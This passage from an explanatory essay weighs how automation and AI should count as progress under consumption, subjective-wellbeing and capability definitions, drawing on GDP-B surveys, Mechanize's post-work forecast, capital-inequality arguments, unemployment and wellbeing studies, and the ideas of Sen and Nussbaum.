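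The second estimate, however, depends heavily on which offers are counted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded the offers of 1 dollar and 1,000 dollars. Including them raises Facebook's estimated contribution to welfare by 2017 from 231 billion dollars to about a trillion.

A camera built into a phone can lower GDP in the same way as the free encyclopaedia. Suppose a shopper used to buy a camera for 100 dollars and a simple phone for 200, and now buys a smartphone with a camera for 200. Unless statisticians adjust for quality, GDP falls by 100 dollars, although the shopper can still do everything they could before and has 100 dollars left over. To value such a camera, the researchers asked 213 Dutch students how much they would have to be paid to give up their phone camera for a month. One in fifty entered a lottery for a real payment, and the researchers sealed the winners' lenses with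 signed tape that broke if peeled off. The median answer was 100 euros.

The same group has since applied the method to AI. In March, for *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for an amount between 1 and 500 dollars. The average value was 124.50 dollars a month, or 172 billion dollars a year across 115 million users. By July the total had reached 183 billion, up from 116 billion a year earlier, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The rise since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

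These totals depend heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. The median user in March wanted only about 11 dollars a month, while 12 percent refused even 500. Multiplying the median by the number of users, as the simpler Facebook calculation does, gives about 16 billion dollars a year instead of 172 billion. The average is the right figure for a total, because an enthusiast's benefit is as real as anyone else's. But nobody in the AI survey had to give anything up, and people often answer carelessly when the money is hypothetical.

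Critics of GDP-B say that GDP already counts free services through advertising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that advertisers pay for the number of views, regardless of how much viewers value the page, and that Wikipedia has no advertisements. A harder problem is that people may want a service only because everyone else has it. If a teenager demanded 50 dollars to quit Facebook while everyone else stayed, the survey would record a benefit of 50 dollars, even if the teenager would prefer a world in which nobody used it.

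The method could inform decisions about automation. Virgin Media O2 could ask its customers how much they value the hours it claims to have saved them, and how much they would want in return for never reaching a human adviser again. The adviser's own loss would appear only as lower income.

### Living without wages

If work is only a burden, the best outcome is for machines to do all of it while people keep consuming. In *Life after work*, Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize try to describe that outcome. They accept that wages may collapse, but expect income from dividends, rent, pensions and welfare payments to grow enormously. They call a tenfold rise in GDP "very conservative". If American tax revenue rose in proportion, they say, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than 150,000 dollars a year.

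The argument is coherent, since retired people already live without wages, and many live well. Whether everyone could live well without wages depends on who receives the income that now goes to workers, and the essay gives four reasons for optimism on this point.

The first is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce, according to the essay, and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than 5,700 dollars a month and can retire early at 50. Barnett and colleagues expect humanity to live as Qatari citizens do, with robots in the place of migrants. But Qatar's citizens live comfortably because their state controls one of the world's largest gas fields and shares the proceeds with them. The migrants, who do most of the work, are not eligible for most of those benefits. The comparison shows that a group can live well on income it does not work for if it controls the source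 of that income. It gives no reason to think most of humanity would be in the citizens' position, which is the point in dispute.

Child labour is a better precedent. Children once worked on farms and in factories because their families could not manage without them. Machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments built schools and banned the practice. Few people now think children lost something valuable when they stopped working. However, the children's parents had rising wages. Full automation would remove the parents' wages too, so families would have to live on investments or state support.

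Barnett and colleagues reply that states have become steadily more generous. Public social spending in rich countries has risen from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent today. This is evidence for their view, but governments increased spending while they depended on workers to run the economy and pay most of the taxes. The tenfold rise in tax revenue also requires a new tax base, because income and payroll taxes now fall largely on wages.

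They next claim that the rich have little political power. They cite research finding that campaign spending has only small effects on votes, and argue that wealthy people would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could. Progressive taxes do show that the rich don't get everything they want, but not that they would stay weak once nobody needed workers. Owners also have some power apart from campaign spending, because they can move their money abroad. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, thinks this is probably the main reason governments already tax income from capital more lightly than income from labour.

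Barnett and colleagues admit that some people who own nothing could "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve", but they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Most families own something, such as a house or a pension, and they expect even a little capital to be enough. According to Trammell and Patel, however, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent own no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house in Kansas City would not become much more productive if robots took over the economy. The essay's reassurance also does not cover most of the world's people, who live outside rich democracies.

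### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel think full automation would produce extreme inequality unless governments stepped in. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth tends to concentrate in fewer hands, which they think was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each new piece earned less and the workers who used it became more valuable. Wages rose, which counteracted the concentration of wealth. Robots that need no workers would remove this correction, because an additional robot would be useful however many there already were. The share of income going to capital would then rise towards 100 percent.

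Trammell and Patel measure the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If income came only from capital and everybody held the same mix of investments, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Because ownership of shares is much more concentrated than ownership of houses, they suggest it could reach something like 0.95. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

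Jones and Klenow's formula can be used to weigh that inequality against the growth Mechanize expects. If consumption had a Gini of 0.95 and were lognormally distributed, as the simple formula assumes, average consumption would have to rise about fortyfold before Rawls was as well off as in mid-2000s America, or nearly thirtyfold if he also gets credit for never having to work. At a Gini of 0.75, a little over threefold would be enough. The rich save much of their income, so consumption would probably be less unequal than a Gini of 0.95 implies. Still, the tenfold growth that Barnett and colleagues expect would leave Rawls much better off at a Gini of 0.75 and much worse off at 0.95.

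The calculation fails if anyone is left with nothing, because the logarithm of a person's consumption falls without limit as that consumption approaches zero. So no amount of growth for others could persuade Rawls to accept a real chance of starving. The consumption view therefore supports full automation only when combined with a reliable way of sharing the proceeds.

Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on capital, especially on large inheritances. They think democracies could find this easier than redistribution is today, because there would be no need to reward hard work and voters tend to resent inherited fortunes more than earned ones. But capital would also become easier to move. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in a high-tax and a low-tax country, and reinvests all the returns in the low-tax one. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax holding would be twice the size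 of the other after a little over eight years. At 100 percent, this would take less than a year. The tax would probably need international agreement, which low-tax countries would have strong reason to refuse.

Other economists reach similar conclusions. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) argues that automation already raises inequality by increasing the income of capital owners as well as the pay of skilled workers. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) models an economy in which machines gradually take over every task. It works out when all national income would go to the owners of capital, and recommends a tax-funded basic income in that case. The outlook is worse between countries, since a basic income in America would not help a garment worker in Bangladesh. Poor countries have caught up by combining imported machines with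 cheap labour, but this stops working once machines can replace the labour, as a 2021 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, cited by Trammell and Patel, points out.

All of this assumes that machines can eventually replace people almost everywhere. Trammell and Patel agree that if some important tasks still need a person, demand for labour could soar and workers' share of income might even rise, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model when a few tasks always stay human. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the essay treats many separate questions as one, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. That is fair, but the world described in *Life after work* depends on the same assumption about machines, so a reader who rejects the forecast of extreme inequality because machines will not replace everybody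 is also rejecting that world.

Workers' share of US income has fallen. In the third quarter of 2026, they received 52.7 percent of business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The average was 62.4 percent in the 1980s and has been 55.5 percent since 2020 (Scheid, S&P Global, 2026). At the 1980s share, the same output would have given workers about 18 percent more pay. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

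AI did not start this decline. GDN Online attributes the fall over recent decades to weaker unions and globalisation, among other things, and Scheid credits AI with only part of the recent rise in productivity. Workers can also earn more even as their share of a growing total falls. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay after inflation rose by 0.7 percent, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent. This is far from the collapse in wages that Barnett and colleagues predict, but it means that a growing share of American income already reaches people only through ownership or government payments.

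### Wanting to contribute

Suppose the sharing problem were solved and every adult received 150,000 dollars a year. Many people would still object that they want to contribute as well as consume. An adviser who is good at calming angry customers may care about being useful to them, and the payment would not replace that. On this view, producing things for others is part of a good life, so Smith's sentence is wrong about people even if it is right about laws that protect manufacturers.

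The consumption theorist can reply that paid work is only one way to contribute. Parents, carers, volunteers and neighbours do a great deal for other people without a wage, and many of them would do more if they didn't have to spend forty hours a week at a paid job. Plenty of paid jobs contribute little. If people want to be useful, shorter hours and a secure income should help them.

This is a good reply for somebody whose children or neighbours need them, but it works less well for somebody offering skills that machines have overtaken. A retired adviser could volunteer on a helpline, but if callers get better answers from software, they may be talking to the volunteer out of kindness. Help can be valuable because of who gives it, as when a grandchild visits, or because it works, and full automation would leave people much less of the second kind to give.

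A defender of the measure could also include the wish to contribute in the formula, as one more thing that people value. That would change the result considerably. Jones and Klenow estimate the burden of work by assuming that the average American worker in the prime of life would need exactly an hour's after-tax pay to work one more hour. This applies only to the last hour of the week. The formula then treats every earlier hour as a burden too, though a smaller one, and the gain of 40 to 50 percent from ending work depends on this. Somebody who would happily work twenty hours a week for nothing, and works another twenty for the money, could make the same choice about the last hour, yet would lose something if the job disappeared, even on full pay.

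People's choices about overtime cannot show how many workers are like this. One way to find out is to ask people how their lives are going before and after they lose a job, and compare the answers with the change in their income.

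## Progress as subjective wellbeing

People who lose their jobs in Britain rate their life satisfaction almost half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 10, not counting the effect of lost wages, and their ratings stay low for as long as they are out of work. These estimates appear in HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which British officials use to assess public projects. Jones and Klenow's formula would count the same people's time out of work as a gain in leisure.

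The subjective wellbeing definition equates progress with people's lives going better by their own account. Its supporters argue that people are the best judges of their own lives. Economists who add up consumption have to guess how it affects people, and philosophers who list good things have to assume that the list suits everybody. Asking people directly avoids both problems. It also captures the effects of things that nobody buys or sells, such as friendship, traffic noise or dread of going to work. For instance, British people who are hardly ever lonely rate their lives about 0.7 points higher than people who are occasionally lonely. That gap is bigger than the one for unemployment, though loneliness may not cause all of it.

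### What researchers ask

Since 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked a large sample of adults, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). It also asks how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before. Other researchers prompt people on their phones several times a day to report how they feel at that moment.

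Life satisfaction is a judgement about life as a whole, and it can differ from how somebody feels from hour to hour. A nurse on night shifts may be tired and anxious for much of the week and still think her life is going well, partly because of the work that tires her. If a machine took over the night shift, she might feel better from day to day but be less satisfied with her life. Anyone who judges automation by wellbeing must therefore first choose which of the two to measure.

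Satisfaction ratings from 0 to 10 carry real information, even though satisfaction has no unit and nobody can check a single answer. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested this with surveys that followed tens of thousands of people over time in Germany, Britain and Australia. People who gave a low rating to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and the chance of leaving rose fairly evenly with each step down the scale.

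### The price of a point

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. HM Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a training scheme raises satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the gain is worth £2,600 a year for each participant.

The lower end of the range comes from health policy. The government already valued a year of life in full health at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and officials assumed that a person at about 1 would be indifferent between living and dying. A healthy year is then worth seven points, so each point is worth about £10,000. The assumption about indifference is shaky. A small British survey put the point nearer 2, which would raise the value of a WELLBY to about £11,700.

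The upper end comes from the effect of income. HM Treasury uses an estimate in which life satisfaction, $S$, rises with the logarithm of yearly income, $M$:

$$S=\text{constant}+1.96\,\ln M$$

An extra pound then adds $1.96/M$ points, so a whole point is worth $M/1.96$ pounds. At average British earnings of £30,673, that comes to about £15,600. The recommended £13,000 is the midpoint of the two rounded figures.

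At this price, a year of unemployment causes a loss worth £5,980 (0.46 × £13,000) on top of lost wages. Officials use the same price for everybody, so a cleaner's point counts as much as a banker's. A method based on what each person would pay would give the banker more weight.

The latest edition of *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's general manual for judging spending proposals, still includes the WELLBY, but the detailed wellbeing guidance dates from 2021. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), when an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance, she offered a meeting with a minister but made no commitment.

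### Does growth make people happier?

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country. But Americans as a whole were not clearly happier in 1970 than in the late 1940s, although their incomes had grown a great deal. These findings, known as the Easterlin paradox, cast doubt on the argument that automation should make people happier because machines raise output and richer people rate their lives more highly.

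Easterlin's main explanation was that people judge their income by what others around them have, so a rise in income makes a person happier but does little if everyone else's income rises too. People also get used to what they have. If he was right, the tenfold rise in GDP that Mechanize's founders expect could leave life satisfaction roughly where it is now.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) replied with surveys from many more countries. People in rich countries were more satisfied than people in poor ones, by about as much as the link between income and satisfaction within countries would predict. This is hard to explain if satisfaction depends only on how people's incomes compare with their neighbours'. They also re-examined Japan, often cited as an example of growth without rising happiness, and found that the Japanese survey had changed its questions several times. In periods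 when the wording stayed the same, satisfaction generally rose as the economy grew. They accepted that the United States had grown much richer since the 1970s without becoming happier.

Easterlin replied that his critics had confused short-term booms with long-term growth. Satisfaction falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, which produces a link with income over a few years. Over periods of ten years or more, he found no significant link between a country's growth rate and its change in happiness. Comparing rich and poor countries can't show whether growth itself makes people happier, because rich countries also tend to have better health and more trustworthy governments.

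Prati and Senik (2025) argue that Americans did become happier, but also raised their standards for rating their lives. Suppose a woman rates her life at 7 in one year and at 7 again five years later, but in the later survey also recalls her life five years earlier as a 6. Either she has forgotten how content she was, or she now expects more from a life she would rate at 7. Prati and Senik take the second view. When they use such answers from old American surveys to correct for this change, wellbeing rises substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, roughly in step with GDP. But the correction relies on memory, and people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it was.

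### Income and feelings

Researchers also disagree about how money affects individuals' feelings. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 answers from a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. The survey asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the previous day. Good feelings increased with income up to about 75,000 dollars a year and then levelled off, but people's overall evaluation of their lives kept rising.

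Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found that average feelings improved steadily with the logarithm of income, well past 200,000 dollars. He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, whose phones prompted them to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

The two researchers then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, divided people in the phone study by how happy they were. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, feelings improved with income up to about 100,000 dollars and hardly at all beyond it. For most others they kept improving, and for the happiest 30 percent they seemed to improve faster above 100,000 dollars than below. The Gallup questions did not detect this because they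 could identify unhappy people but could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. High earners scored, on average, 89 percent of the maximum for good feelings. Heartbreak and clinical depression may be among the miseries that money above a certain level does not relieve.

Killingsworth (2024) has since added surveys of millionaires and billionaires, who were considerably happier than people earning over half a million dollars a year. All of these comparisons are between different people, so the link may arise because happier people earn more. Lotteries provide better evidence of cause. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade afterwards, though the prizes had a much smaller effect on their day-to-day happiness.

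The effect of income on feelings is also small. In the phone study, people with household incomes of 250,000 dollars felt only about 5 points better on a 100-point scale than people with incomes of 15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income affected feelings about as much as a weekend did, and less than a third as much as a headache.

The verdict on automation depends heavily on these disputes. Suppose a wave of automation permanently raises everybody's income by 10 percent, including that of people who lose their jobs for good. On HM Treasury's estimate of the effect of income, the gain would outweigh the non-financial harm of unemployment even if about 40 percent of people lost their jobs. If the effect is as small as in Killingsworth's phone data, which measure feelings rather than satisfaction, the gain would outweigh the harm only if no more than about 4 percent did.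 If Easterlin was right, the gain would make up for hardly any job losses.

### What work does beyond the wage

The estimate of 0.46 points comes from panel surveys, which interview the same people year after year. Researchers hold income and health constant, so the estimate excludes the effect of lost wages. Studies of factory closures, where people lose their jobs regardless of mood or ability, also find large effects. This helps answer the objection that unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs. HM Treasury rates its confidence in the 0.46 estimate as "high".

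How much of this harm automation causes depends on whether the people it displaces find other work. The Green Book tells officials to assume by default that a project creates no extra jobs overall, because the people it hires would otherwise have worked elsewhere. A wellbeing theorist who made the same assumption about job losses would see little harm in automation beyond the upheaval of changing jobs. The harm becomes large only when people stay out of work, as many American men without degrees now do.

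The classic study of long-term unemployment took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly everybody depended on one textile factory. The factory closed at the start of the Great Depression, and a team led by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel moved in to study the effects. Borrowing from the village library fell by about half, although the team had expected that people with so much free time might read more or take up politics. The unemployed men walked more slowly down the main street than the women did, and stopped more often. One woman who missed her old job told the team that without it, "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

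Marienthal's unemployed were also very poor, so the study could not separate the effects of losing work from the effects of losing money. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that could. It randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law forbids refugees to take formal jobs, to three groups. One group got a job for eight weeks. On about three days a week, they walked around their part of the camp four times and counted what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. Another group got the same amount of money without the job, and a control group got only a small fee for answering surveys.

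The job raised an index of mental wellbeing, which included depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, by 0.21 units. Money alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Workers also reported less illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. At the end, 69 percent were willing to work another week without pay, and most of those still preferred the unpaid job to an easy activity that paid about $2.50.

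This evidence makes the town that bans washing machines to create jobs look less foolish. The researchers invented the job, and it still did the refugees good. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. The benefit did not seem to come from serving the community or meeting people. In Hussam and colleagues' 2021 version of the paper, the effects were concentrated among men, which would fit a conservative community where men are supposed to provide.

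But the experiment tested a light job among people with almost nothing else to do. Only 11 percent of participants had worked in the previous month, and participants spent about eight hours of an ordinary day on things like napping and sitting idle. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other places and kinds of work. People with hobbies, savings and a car would probably gain less from counting neighbours, and nobody in the experiment had to do the job for forty hours a week.

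Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found in a large British panel that moving from unemployment into as little as eight hours' paid work a week clearly improved mental health, and that longer hours added little. If this is right, machines could take over most of people's working time without much harm to wellbeing, provided that the remaining work was shared out. Automation that left half the workforce on full hours and the other half with none would be much worse for wellbeing, even if total hours and incomes were the same.

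### The puzzle of retirement

Retired people also have no job, but most don't behave like the people of Marienthal. Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2018) studied older Americans. They used pension eligibility ages to separate the effect of retirement from the effect of poor health that pushes people to retire. Retirement raised life satisfaction within the first four years and improved health later.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people in a German panel became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after and their income and daily routine barely changed. People who retired from a job showed little change on average. Apparently, the feeling that they ought to be working had hurt the unemployed, and it went away once they could call themselves pensioners.

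This is the optimists' best evidence. If everyone were in effect retired under full automation, unemployment might lose its stigma, and much of the harm found in the panel studies would disappear. But retired people have usually worked for decades, so they can feel that they have earned their rest, and their friends are retiring at the same time. An 18-year-old who has never worked has no such record. No study has followed a whole society into early retirement, so we can't tell from the German pensioners or the people of Marienthal how today's teenagers would cope.

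### Robots and AI at work

Most automation changes jobs without abolishing them, so the wellbeing of people who stay in work matters too. HM Treasury lists how life satisfaction varies across kinds of jobs in Europe, drawing on a 2018 book by the economist Andrew Clark and colleagues.

| Feature of the job | Difference in life satisfaction (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Often keeps the worker from giving time to family | −0.49 |
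| Dangerous | −0.37 |
| High time pressure | −0.11 |
| Secure | +0.23 |
| High autonomy | +0.23 |
| Great variety | +0.25 |
| Supportive co-workers | +0.27 |

These estimates compare workers with one another, and HM Treasury has less confidence in them than in the figure for unemployment. Still, they suggest that a machine that takes over the dangerous part of a job could raise a worker's wellbeing nearly as much as losing a job lowers it. A machine that takes the variety out of a job, or lets the boss watch every move, could make the job worse even if the pay stays the same.

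Industrial robots seem to have made work somewhat less meaningful. *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with the number of robots in each of 14 industries. It estimates that doubling the number of robots per worker makes work feel 0.9 percent less meaningful and reduces workers' sense of autonomy by 1 percent. According to Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful*, robot numbers rose by an average of 389 percent between 2005 and 2020, which corresponds to a 3.4 percent loss of meaning and a 4 percent loss of autonomy. These totals scale up the effect of a doubling in proportion, which assumes that each additional robot does as much harm as the first.

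The loss of autonomy was larger for people who did repetitive tasks. It disappeared among people who worked with computers, and so controlled a machine themselves. The study covers only people who still had jobs, so it leaves out those whom the robots replaced. It also measures how people feel about their work rather than about their lives as a whole. A worker could find the job a little duller but be happier overall because the robot does the heavy lifting.

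Other studies of robots have mixed findings. Nikolova and colleagues cite American research in which robots reduced workplace injuries but worsened mental health and increased deaths from drug and alcohol abuse. German studies have reached conflicting results on whether robots harm mental health. Schwabe and Castellacci's *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* (2020) found that robots in Norwegian local labour markets made workers more afraid of being replaced, and that this fear lowered job satisfaction, mainly among the low-skilled. About 40 percent of the workers sampled had this fear. Most of them probably still had their jobs, so automation can lower wellbeing without displacing anyone.

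The evidence on AI is newer and less consistent. *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023) reported that German workers in occupations more exposed to AI had become less satisfied with their lives and jobs. The published version, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025), found no sizeable harm in data from 2000 to 2020 and, if anything, better health, perhaps because jobs had become less physically demanding. Because the finding changed so much between drafts, it is weak evidence in either direction. The data also end before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the systems that now handle calls and write software.

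Studies published in 2026 mostly ask workers about AI directly. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, used a 2023 survey of 5,742 Finnish employees. Those who used AI were not consistently more or less satisfied with their jobs, but they were more enthusiastic about their work and more absorbed in it. Only 9 percent used AI, and fewer than 2 percent fully agreed that it was essential to their work, so the survey could easily have missed an effect. Finland's generous safety net may also make new technology less frightening there than elsewhere.

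In a 2026 survey of American workers, those who used AI for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with their lives, according to *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*. The association remained after adjusting for education, income, occupation and working from home. But *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* reports that, among more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, those with more exposure to AI at work were slightly less satisfied.

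The two surveys may both be right, because they measure different things. The American survey counts tasks for which workers use AI, while the European measure also includes software that allocates work and tracks workers. Together with the finding about robots and computers, this suggests that workers do better when they direct the machine than when it directs them. This is still a guess, since both surveys show only associations, and ambitious people may be both happier and quicker to adopt AI. None of these surveys can show how AI affects the wellbeing of customers or of people who no longer have a job.

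### Can people be wrong about their own lives?

Even if every study found that automation raised life satisfaction, some philosophers would doubt that this was progress, because people can report satisfaction with lives that are going badly. A worker who has never known a safe factory may rate her life highly because she has stopped hoping for anything better. Amartya Sen used such adaptive preferences to argue for judging lives by capability.

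Supporters of the wellbeing definition can answer that people adapt to fewer things than Sen's argument suggests. HM Treasury reports that people largely get used to promotions and divorce, but not to unemployment, noise or disagreeable working conditions. They can add that when people do adapt, they suffer less, and a measure ought to record that. This reply is persuasive for somebody who has lost the use of a leg and built a good life, but less so for the factory worker, who would want a safer factory if she knew one was possible.

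Shifts in how people use the scale cause a different problem. The factory worker might feel as bad as ever but answer 7 for a feeling that a richer person would call 4. Researchers can partly correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary lives and then adjusting each person's answers. Comparing the same people over a year or two also avoids much of the problem, since few people change their use of the scale that fast. The problem is most serious for comparisons across generations, where Easterlin and his critics disagree most.

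In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone connected to it would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them. If so, there is more to a good life than how it feels.

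Automation could produce a milder version of the same case. If the retired adviser on the helpline never finds out that callers ring him out of kindness, his life satisfaction stays high. Many people would still think his life has gone less well than he believes.

One reply to Nozick is that people refuse the machine because they distrust it or dislike change. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already living in such a machine. When they knew nothing about their real life outside, nearly half chose to stay. Attachment to the life they know therefore explains part of Nozick's result, but about half were still willing to give up everything familiar to live in reality.

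Another reply, from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, is that satisfaction counts only when it is informed and the person's own. The volunteer's satisfaction rests on a mistake, so it does not show that his life is going well. This condition still lets people judge their own lives, but no survey checks whether respondents have the facts. A defender who accepts it has to treat the official figures as rough evidence of wellbeing rather than as wellbeing itself.

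The evidence hardest to reconcile with this definition is that people don't always choose what they expect to make them happiest. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones (2012) asked Americans to choose between hypothetical options and predict which would make them happier. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. People usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, but some knowingly chose the other, more often when it offered a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, higher status or a happier family.

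Defenders of this definition reply that people predict their own happiness badly, as HM Treasury's guidance also warns, so their later ratings deserve more trust than their choices. That may be true of someone who accepts a longer commute for a bigger house, but it does not explain why people would choose an option they expect to make them less happy. The definition starts from the claim that people are the best judges of their own lives, and some people value control over their lives for its own sake.

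## Progress as capability

Suppose a town has a fixed sum of money to divide between a man who cannot walk and a man who gets unusual pleasure from everything he buys. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, used a case like this to test the standards by which philosophers and economists compared people's lives. If the aim is to maximize total happiness, more of the money should go to the man who enjoys it more. The disabled man then gets fewer pounds and less happiness from each one. John Rawls compared people by their rights, income and other goods that everyone wants, and on his theory the disability makes no difference to the man's share.

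A rule that helps whoever is least happy would do better if the man is unhappy, but he may have a cheerful temperament or a strong faith, or may never have expected much. Then none of these standards gives the town a reason to buy him a wheelchair. Sen concluded that anyone who still wants to buy it must care about what the man is able to do. He called such abilities "basic capabilities", and his examples were moving about, getting enough to eat, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community.

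This argument led to the capability definition of progress, which is a wider choice of lives that people have reason to value. On this view, output and consumption matter because of what they let people do. Happiness also matters, but it is one good among others, and it is a poor guide to whether someone needs help such as a wheelchair.

### From a bicycle to a choice of lives

Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, explained capability with the example of a bicycle. The bicycle is a good, and one of its characteristics is that it provides transport. Transport gives the owner the ability to get about, which may give the owner pleasure. Sen thought the ability to get about came closest to what people mean by a standard of living. Owning a bicycle does not help somebody who cannot ride it, and a cheerful person stuck at home may be happy without living well.

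To get around on a bicycle she owns, a woman still needs good balance, a road clear of snow and neighbours who do not think it shameful for women to cycle. Philosophers call these conversion factors because they affect how far a person can turn goods into things she can do or be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* sorts them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions.

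Sen's notation puts the pieces together. Let $x_i$ be the goods that person $i$ has, and $c(x_i)$ their characteristics. Let $f_i$ be one way in which the person can use them. The result is a list of functionings, $b_i$, which are the things the person in fact does and is:

$$b_i=f_i(c(x_i))$$

Now let $X_i$ be all the bundles of goods that the person could get, and $F_i$ all the ways of using them that are open to that person. The capability set, $Q_i$, contains every life the person could lead:

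$$Q_i=\{\,f_i(c(x_i))\;:\;f_i\in F_i,\;x_i\in X_i\,\}$$

Leßmann explains that, for getting about, $X_i$ covers whether somebody can get a bike or pay the bus fare, and $F_i$ covers whether they can ride the bike or use the bus. Two neighbours with the same income have roughly the same $X$, but if only one can ride a bike, their capability sets differ.

The distinction between $b$ and $Q$ explains Sen's best-known example. A man fasting for his religion and a man with no food may eat the same amount and be equally undernourished, but only the fasting man could choose to eat more.

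Similarly, a woman who retired early by choice and a call-centre adviser who cannot find another job both work no hours. If they have the same income, Jones and Klenow's formula assigns both the same leisure. On the capability view, the retired woman is better off because she could choose between working and stopping.

### People who have learned not to ask

Surveys of life satisfaction might detect the adviser's misfortune, since people rarely get used to unemployment. These surveys work less well when people have adapted to a hardship. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen described a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health. Among widows the figure was 2.5 percent, although widows in Bengal were generally among the most deprived. The widows are unlikely to have been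 that much healthier. Sen thought they had learned not to regard their own health as something to complain about.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma had carried bricks on her head for decades at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. Men could move on to moulding bricks, which was lighter and better paid, but women could not. Jayamma did not resent this, because she had never thought it could be otherwise.

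Automation could produce the same adaptation without much suffering. People who have always had software draft their difficult letters will not miss being able to do it themselves. They may rate their lives in surveys as highly as their parents did, even though they can do one fewer thing without a machine.

The argument is risky, since an official who can dismiss people's contentment as adaptation could dismiss any of their views the same way. Sen did not go that far. He objected to judging lives only by pleasure and satisfied desires, but was willing to count them alongside facts such as whether somebody is hungry, cold or oppressed. Widows' low expectations are a reason to send a doctor, but each widow remains free to refuse treatment.

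### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen never published a fixed list of the capabilities that matter, but Nussbaum named ten central ones: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, the ability to form and revise a plan for one's own life; affiliation with other people; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's environment.

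To have political control over their environment, people must be able to take part in the choices that govern their lives. To have material control, they must be able to hold property and look for jobs on an equal basis with others. In a job, they must be able "to work as a human being", using their own judgement and having relationships of mutual recognition with other workers.

Each person should have all ten capabilities up to some threshold, which each country sets for itself. Having a lot of one does not make up for having too little of another. A warehouse worker whose headset dictates every movement falls short on practical reason at work, and a pay rise does not fix that, though it may help in other ways.

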